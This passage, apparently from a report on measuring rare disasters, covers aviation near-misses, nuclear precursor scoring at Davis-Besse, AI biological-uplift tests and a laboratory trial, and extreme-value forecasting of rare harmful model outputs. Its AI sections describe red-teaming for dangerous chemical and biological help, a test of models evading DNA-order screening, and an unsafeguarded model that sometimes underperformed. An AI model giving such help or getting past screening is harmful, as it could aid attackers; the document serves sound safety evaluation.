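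Reporting bias matters less when analysts read reports to find causes rather than to estimate rates. Ten pilots who describe the same confusing taxiway have identified a problem, whether they are ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand. If reports double after an airline stops punishing people for mistakes, its incident rate looks worse, but analysts have more reports to learn from. Flight-data monitoring directly reduces the bias, because the recorder registers a fast approach whether or not the pilot mentions it. It can't record why the pilot was rushing, so flight data and pilot reports work best together.

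The FAA made a similar argument. In its study, it accepted that accident and incident data couldn't distinguish one major airline from another, but called incident and inspection data essential for finding the causes of future accidents. Finding causes this way depends on written reports, though, and many are missing. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa.

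### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Precursors to the collision were on record. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. A helicopter at the maximum height for its route along the Potomac's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching runway 33. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters near the airport in which a helicopter and an airplane came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. A map of the encounters showed several clusters, including one around the collision site.

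Unlike the rates Barnett studied, these encounters were on the same hazard pathway as the disaster, and the data came from tracking aircraft instead of from pilots' reports. The data also showed where the encounters happened. A national rate of near-collisions would have hidden the problem, just as pooled refinery counts hide one dangerous site. The map also had clusters north and south of the airport where nobody collided, so it was less precise than it looks in hindsight. But the FAA didn't need to predict which cluster would produce a crash in order to move the helicopters away from the runway approaches.

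A working group had also examined the cause of one near miss. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the group formed after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. It recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but couldn't produce any record of reviewing this one.

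The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data and act on recommendations among the probable causes. The NTSB wants the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of where close encounters occur. The number counted depends on the definition. FLYING magazine reported an earlier count of over 15,000 near misses at Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024, of which 85 were extremely close. The NTSB also asked the Army to start flight-data monitoring for its helicopters and to find out what stops its pilots from using the existing reporting systems.

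## Davis-Besse and the scoring of near-accidents at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses indicators to decide how closely to inspect each reactor. It separately scores near-accidents by the chance that each would have damaged the reactor's core by overheating and possibly melting the fuel. Early in 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had perfect indicators, but the NRC later gave the plant's condition at that time the worst score of any event between 1992 and 2024.

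### How the colours work

The NRC adopted its present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000. Plant operators report performance indicators, such as failures of important safety systems, unplanned changes in power and the rate at which cooling water leaks. The NRC combines these with its own inspectors' findings and gives each result a colour. Green means acceptable performance, and white, yellow and red mean increasing danger.

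For inspection findings, each colour stands for a range of calculated increases in the chance of core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* lists these ranges and the scoring programme's names for events of the same size.

| Colour | Increase in the chance of core damage | Name in the scoring programme |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor |
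| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | Important precursor; "significant" from 1 in 1,000 |

Each year the NRC places every reactor in one of five categories. Those in the top category get only the baseline inspections, which still take thousands of hours per reactor. A reactor with one or two problems of low safety significance drops to the second category and gets a supplementary inspection. Reactors in the next two categories get more oversight, and those in the fifth are shut down, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*. For 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, so the categories give an auditor little help in telling reactors apart.

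### A hole in the reactor's lid

A reactor vessel holds the nuclear fuel and the hot, pressurised water that cools it. At Davis-Besse, the vessel's lid weighed 80 tons and was made of carbon steel about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through carbon steel.

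In March 2002 workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. Water leaking from a cracked nozzle had corroded through the steel, and only the lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, was holding back the water. The lining wasn't designed to do this, and it had bulged and begun to crack. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's report, notes that workers found the cavity by chance while repairing the nozzle. It gives the cavity's area as 20 to 30 square inches, while the NRC later put the area of exposed lining at about 16.5 square inches.

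If the lining had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted unless the backup systems worked. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Davis-Besse had received only green results since the NRC began colour-coding them. The NRC had also rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer for years before that. The corrosion went undetected for at least four years, so it was under way both before and after the colour-coding began.

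### The signs, and why no indicator showed them

The plant had plenty of physical symptoms, and the NRC's inspectors knew about most of them.

| Sign | Earlier | Before the discovery | How people explained it or dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of cooling water | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute | 0.15 to 0.25 from mid-1999 | Well below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
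| Clogged filters in radiation monitors | New filters monthly | Clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 | FirstEnergy tried repeatedly to fix it |
| Rust particles in those filters | Not reported | Present in 1999 | Inspectors called it a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust-coloured deposits on the lid | Not reported | Photographed in 2000 | Inspectors assumed FirstEnergy would clean the lid |

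The leakage indicator tracked the right hazard, but its threshold was too high to catch the leak. The NRC set the limit in 1973, based on what instruments could then measure. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Operators calculate unexplained leakage by comparing the water they should have with the water they can account for. The result varies so much from day to day that it is sometimes negative, and this variation can easily hide a leak that small.

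The plant's total leakage had more than doubled, however. An indicator that compared the leakage with the plant's own past, rather than with the limit, would have registered the change. But the leak rate was a weaker clue than it seems in hindsight, because the nozzle accounted for at most a little over a quarter of the increase, and a faulty relief valve had already explained an earlier, larger rise. The rust was better evidence, because it showed that steel was corroding somewhere.

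The NRC had no indicator for rust, clogged filters or cooler cleanings. Its inspectors had mentioned some of these signs in their reports before 2000. The new oversight process then limited reports to issues of more than minor significance, and inspectors stopped mentioning the signs.

Good ratings also led the NRC to look less hard for problems, which made it less likely that anyone would find evidence to change a green rating. Plants that the NRC considered good performers received less attention at its assessment meetings, and the regional office sent its limited staff to plants with known problems. In 2000 the NRC dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion-control programmes because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

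The NRC and the industry had considered this hazard in 1993. According to an NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, they judged that leaking nozzles were unlikely to cause serious corrosion because someone would detect the leaks first. They relied on leak detection without having shown that it could find leaks of the relevant size.

No indicator measured how FirstEnergy balanced safety against production. For over a decade, mainly to save money, the company had put off alterations that would have let workers inspect the lid properly. It also restarted the reactor after shutdowns despite known leaks. GAO wanted the NRC to develop measures of safety culture as an early warning. The NRC refused, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants. GAO had the better case, since a regulator can collect such evidence without telling managers what to do. But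 the Norwegian surveys suggest that measures of culture would at best have marked Davis-Besse for closer inspection, without directing inspectors to the lid.

### How the cavity came to light

The search that led to the cavity began in spring 2001, when inspections at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks could make a nozzle snap off. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

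All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and the NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. But its officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown because of one, and the reactor had to be shut down to get that proof. They settled on 16 February as the shutdown date.

The NRC had also calculated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a nozzle would break off and cause a leak at 0.02 a year, and the chance that such a leak would lead to core damage at 0.0027. Together, these put the chance of core damage at 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500. For the seven extra weeks of operation, the NRC estimated a risk of 5 in a million, though prorating the annual figure gives about 7 in a million. Both are at least ten times the limit of 0.5 in a million in the NRC's guidance for relaxing safety requirements. NRC officials told GAO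 that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere.

The calculation left out corrosion. GAO's consultants thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the result was of questionable value.

### Scoring an event after it happens

The scoring programme, called the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, grew out of a 1978 review of reactor risk studies. The review committee recommended that analysts apply the methods used in those studies to potentially serious events at real plants. The NRC set up the programme after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor's core partly melted.

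The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency scores near-accidents. Plant operators must report certain failures and emergencies, and a national laboratory screens the 100 to 200 reports that arrive each year and discards about 85% of them. An NRC analyst examines the rest using a risk model of the plant involved. The model contains the chains of failures that could lead to core damage and a probability for each link.

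The analyst changes the model to match the event. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and equipment that worked or wasn't needed usually keeps its original probability. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the core. If the event was an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the chance that core damage would have followed. If it was a hidden fault, the score is the extra chance of core damage during the time the fault existed. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator can comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

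The score weights each near-accident by a conditional probability, which takes account of what else was out of order at the plant at the time. Norway's regulator instead gives leaks fixed weights. Barnett based his weights for airline incidents on past accidents, but there have been too few reactor accidents to do the same for nuclear plants.

### A small event tree

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gave Davis-Besse a score of 0.006, or about 1 in 170, for the year before the discovery, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found two more faults that had existed alongside the damaged lid. Loose debris could have clogged the emergency sump, a pit that collects escaped water so that pumps can return it to the reactor. The high-pressure pumps would also have failed if the water had contained even a little fibrous debris.

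Most of the score comes from one path through an event tree with four possible endings. The lid bursts and causes a large leak, which the NRC estimated had a 0.03 chance of happening over the year. The reactor shuts down, and the emergency systems pump in stored water. When that supply runs out, the pumps must draw on the sump, which has a 0.2 chance of clogging. If it clogs, there is a 0.8 chance that the cooling fails.

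| Outcome | Calculation | Chance over the year |
|---|---|---|
| No large leak | 1 − 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Large leak, sump works | 0.03 × 0.8 | 0.024 |
| Large leak, sump clogs, cooling continues anyway | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.0012 |
| Large leak, sump clogs, core damage | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0048 |

The last line makes up about 80% of the total score. (The table leaves out small chances that other equipment fails.) Smaller leaks account for much of the rest. They were more likely, with a combined chance of almost 0.19, but easier to survive.

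The tree also shows why it matters that the faults existed together. The NRC assessed them one at a time and rated the lid red, the sump yellow and the pumps white, but a count of these ratings would miss how the faults combined. By the NRC's best estimate, the sump fault alone added only a few chances in a million, because large leaks normally happen about five times in a million reactor-years. The corroded lid made a large leak 6,000 times as likely, which made the clogged sump a serious danger.

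### How far to trust the scores

The method gives auditors of rare disasters the graded measure of danger they need without waiting for a meltdown, but its results depend heavily on the model. In late 2001 the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was 0.000054 a year, and in 2005 its score for roughly the same period was 0.006, about 110 times as high. The plant's condition had changed far less than that, and the earlier analysts didn't know about the cavity, the debris or the pumps.

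Even after the discovery, some of the inputs were uncertain. The NRC asked experts to judge how large the cavity had been a year earlier, then simulated how it might have grown. The sump's chance of failing was even more uncertain. It was 0.00005 in the NRC's standard model, but newer research suggested 0.01 to 0.1 for a large leak from the lid without the extra debris, and 0.1 to 0.4 with it. The analysts chose 0.2, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.4. With the standard model's figure, the main chain's probability would be 0.0000015 instead of 0.0048. The NRC didn't calculate a margin of error for the score, but it varied the assumptions and found that the score could reach several hundredths.

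The NRC's plant models are also incomplete. In 2024 most of them still didn't cover fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to estimate those risks separately. Yet the programme's highest score ever, 0.4, was for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. A regulator also can't score anything without a detailed model of how the disaster would unfold, and an auditor of AI companies would have to build one first.

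The NRC's scoring programme is good at ranking known events by how dangerous they were. Its most important limit is that it can't warn of a hazard nobody has noticed. In 2001 the hole in the lid added nothing to the precursor totals because nobody had found it yet.

### Checking the scores against experience

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002 and gives each a score. If the scores are right, their sum should be close to the number of core-damage accidents that such events cause in the long run. The scores add up to 1.06. The events the programme covers included one such accident in that period, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because the core was damaged.

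The agreement is weak evidence. A single accident is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the scores could be far too high or several times too low overall. The Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California together supply 0.7 of the total. The NRC acknowledges that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks.

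The scores also don't identify which accident will come next. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an event with a score of only 0.001, the lowest on the list. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and helped cause the accident there. The Davis-Besse event was valuable because operators elsewhere could have learned from it, just as analysts study airline incidents for their causes.

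The list might have helped to pick out Davis-Besse. The plant had six significant precursors by 1985, twice as many as any other reactor. None involved corrosion of the lid, and the plant had no more in the next 16 years, so its record was poor evidence about its condition in 2001. The early precursors were still a reason to hesitate before deciding that the plant needed less attention.

### The trend since the 1970s

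Forty of the 57 significant precursors date from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s and three from the 1990s. The most recent is Davis-Besse in 2002. US reactors almost certainly became much safer over this period. Changes in method alone can't explain so large a fall, and the NRC thinks it probably undercounted lesser precursors in the early decades, when it screened out many single equipment failures.

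Recent changes are harder to judge. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, but found no significant trend within the decade. Two losses of outside power made up about 65% of the total risk, so that total, like Norway's, depends heavily on a few events.

With only about seven events a year, the lack of any significant increase is weak evidence for Hunter's conclusion that the industry's and the NRC's safety programmes remain effective. If a five-year period had 37 precursors, the next five years would need about 53, a rise of over 40%, for a simple comparison to show a significant increase. Hunter did find a decline among boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types, but this was one of nine tests. If the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of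 at least one such result by luck.

The breakdown by equipment is more useful than the total because it shows inspectors which equipment to check. Failures of emergency diesel generators, which keep the cooling pumps running when outside power fails, produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024. That equals the programme's highest three-year count, set in 1990–1992. However, the increase isn't statistically significant over the decade, and a single faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted twice because it served two reactors.

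## AI and biological weapons: test scores against a laboratory trial

Nobody is known to have carried out a large biological attack with the help of AI, so AI companies have no such disasters to count. Instead they test their models on biology questions and treat a high score as a sign of danger. This inference assumes that a model that answers hard virology questions can also give good advice, that a person with little training can obtain and follow that advice, and that the advice makes up for the missing training, so more people could make a weapon. A test score is direct evidence only for the first of these assumptions.

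AI companies don't have probabilities for these steps like the ones in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant models. The best public evidence on the later steps is a 2025 trial. Novices with AI models did no better at a core set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, even though the leading models were already outscoring experts on written virology tests.

### What the tests measure

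The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a format for this and similar tests in which each question has 4 to 10 statements and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on the virology test.

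The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The score comes from the model's system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average: 22.1% | 58% |
| Planning a long virology project, task 1 | Anthropic's cut-off: 0.80 | 0.81 |
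| Planning a long virology project, task 2 | Anthropic's cut-off: 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Biology experts' rating of the model's help, 0 to 4 | 4: a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

Anthropic calls a virology score notable if it reaches the expert average, but that threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on a similar test about human pathogens, and all of them beat the experts' 31%. Their scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, with the top five within one percentage point of each other. An auditor therefore learns little from a pass, just as they would learn little from a US reactor being in the top safety category, which includes 90 of the country's 95 reactors.

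In other tests, a model carries out a task on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks that combine biology with software, and every AI agent tested beat the median expert on all three. The researchers also ran one model's instructions for a laboratory robot three times in a real laboratory, and they worked. Few benchmarks are checked even this much against the physical world.

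Anthropic plans to stop using a computer-based test from the research organisation SecureBio that measures whether a model can get round the security checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The test's automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would, and the company increasingly doubts that the results are meaningful.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. On Anthropic's scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. These ratings cover more of the pathway than a written test does, but they come from a few people who can disagree widely. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

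Refusals also lower a model's scores, so Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people, 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

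The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

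Five tasks used harmless substitutes to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
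| Growing cells, only those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

(The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.)

The AI group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

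Several secondary results favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently.)

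After the trial, Hong and colleagues also decided to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results deserve some weight, but less than their number suggests. The researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. The 22 steps aren't independent, because someone who gets stuck early misses all the later steps of that task. The evidence still best supports a modest benefit, because most of the results are in that direction.

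### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and had sized the trial to detect that difference. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Individual refineries have the same problem of too few events.

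The trial therefore can't rule out that AI helped, even by the roughly twofold improvement it was designed to detect. But mid-2025 models clearly didn't enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. Only four of the 77 participants in the AI group completed it, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

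Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits Anthropic's red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, in which users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists.

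The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues used models of about the same generation and got a very different result. Its 57 participants, also novices in biology, worked on eight sets of written and programming tasks, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

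The bottom of that range nearly equals the top of the laboratory trial's range. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on test accuracy and the other on completing a laboratory task. But an auditor who used the test ratio to estimate the laboratory ratio would probably have overestimated how much AI helped in the laboratory.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. In support of this, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that people don't use the models as effectively as they could. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

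The models of the time also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, for SecureBio and RAND) reanalysed the AI group's notebooks and conversations from the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of the 60 succeeded.

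Of the 29 who started correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If a better model had led all 60 to start correctly and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands. Still, better advice could have roughly doubled the number of successes at this task without anyone becoming better at laboratory work.

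Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The null result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but only another trial could show how poor. No later laboratory trial of similar size seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Active Site has called for regular repeats of the trial.

### From scores to thresholds

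Anthropic uses its tests to decide whether a model has crossed either of two capability thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to make novel weapons.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. The company doesn't wait for proof that a model has crossed the lower threshold. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 supported only the conclusion that the model "may" have done so. This caution is sensible despite the laboratory trial, because unnecessary safeguards would lead to some biologists being refused help, whereas missing a real danger could contribute to mass deaths.

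Reaching the lower threshold also leads to practical changes, which BP's leak counts at Texas City never did. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier public models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones.

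Deciding whether a model has reached the higher threshold depends much more on judgement. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 skilled people on one automated test of biological design, but Anthropic considers success on this test necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. Anthropic bases its case that recent models remain below the threshold mainly on weaknesses that human reviewers found. They found that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans, gave figures that were guesses, and rarely had new ideas.

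These judgements have become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so a verdict of "not crossed" may mean something different before and after the update. Anthropic also chooses its own cut-offs and makes the final decision, so it can interpret borderline evidence in its own favour.

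In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but criticised the method. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans on harmless topics. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

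Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The question is fair, and it resembles the British regulator HSE's advice that hazardous plants set their warning levels in advance. Without a preset figure, a company can accept each small increase because the last one did no harm.

Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The laboratory trial provides some support for this doubt. Its participants failed partly because of specific mistakes that newer models don't make, and once a model stops making such mistakes, participants' success could rise much faster than the model's test scores. Another trial could detect the change, but probably not before the model's release. Hong and colleagues published their results about six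 months after their trial ended, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between September and early November 2026.

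## Predicting rare misbehaviour before an AI model is released

An AI company might test a new model on a few thousand prompts, but after release people may use it billions of times. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million uses. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 0.03% chance of catching it. At a billion uses a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. By the rule of three, the company would need 30 million test answers without the behaviour to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million.

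Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an early description of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If a behaviour's probability is much lower than one divided by the number of samples, the count is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. They studied a deliberately simple behaviour, in which a model rates one particular word (or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Choosing a single word is very different from taking a dangerous action. To forecast more realistic behaviour, researchers at Anthropic borrowed a statistical method that road safety researchers had already applied to near-crashes.

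### Estimating crashes from near-crashes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a dataset, such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of processes, the extremes follow one of three standard shapes, so a researcher can fit a curve to the most extreme values on record and extend it to values that nobody has observed.

In road safety, one measure of a near-crash is the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In a crash, this time reaches zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how researchers fit a curve to the shortest times and use it to estimate the chance of a crash.

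Suppose cameras at a junction record 100 encounters a month with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, ten under 1 second and one under half a second. The count falls tenfold with each half-second reduction, so extrapolating to zero gives an estimate of 0.1 crashes a month, or about one every ten months, even if no crash has been observed there.

Barnett had to choose a weight for each kind of runway incursion. Extreme value theory doesn't need such weights. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the method estimates the risk of an accident from how close the near misses came, without assuming a fixed ratio between near misses and accidents.

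Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) checked such estimates against recorded right-angle collisions at city junctions. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. At seven of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the confidence interval for the site's recorded crashes. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short, but based on a simulation, they estimated that three to six weeks of observation would be about as informative as four years of crash records. The results are mixed, but they do test the estimates against the harm itself, which has never been done for the refiners' lower-tier indicators.

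The method assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same smooth process that produces near-crashes. There will be fewer crashes than the curve predicts if most drivers brake hard in the last half-second, and there may be more if most crashes involve drivers who never looked up.

### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models. Its equivalent of the time to collision is a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that prompt shows the behaviour being tested for. Because a model's answers are partly random, it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. A test that takes one answer per prompt would most likely record a pass for that request, just as it would for one the model always refuses.

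They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that among the highest-scoring prompts, the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

ψ(n) = c + d ln n

Here ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

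Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 10^−4, and the tenth-highest, which one prompt in 100 reaches, is 10^−6. For simplicity, the line here passes through these two points instead of being fitted to ten. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of prompts grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Because the line is straight in ψ, the exponent shrinks by another third of its current value with every further tenfold increase.

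| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would have a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful answers. But if users sent 100,000 such prompts after release, the forecast implies about a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer, although even the worst prompt would usually fail to produce one.

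To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the release, so they could compare the forecasts with the actual results. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

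The forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error fell to a factor of 16 to 29. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a company more likely to release an unsafe model.

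An error of that size would make forecasts useless for most purposes, but it is more tolerable here because the probabilities range over many powers of ten and the alternative is a count of zero. The method did better on a more practical task, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the harmful instructions. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 or less, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

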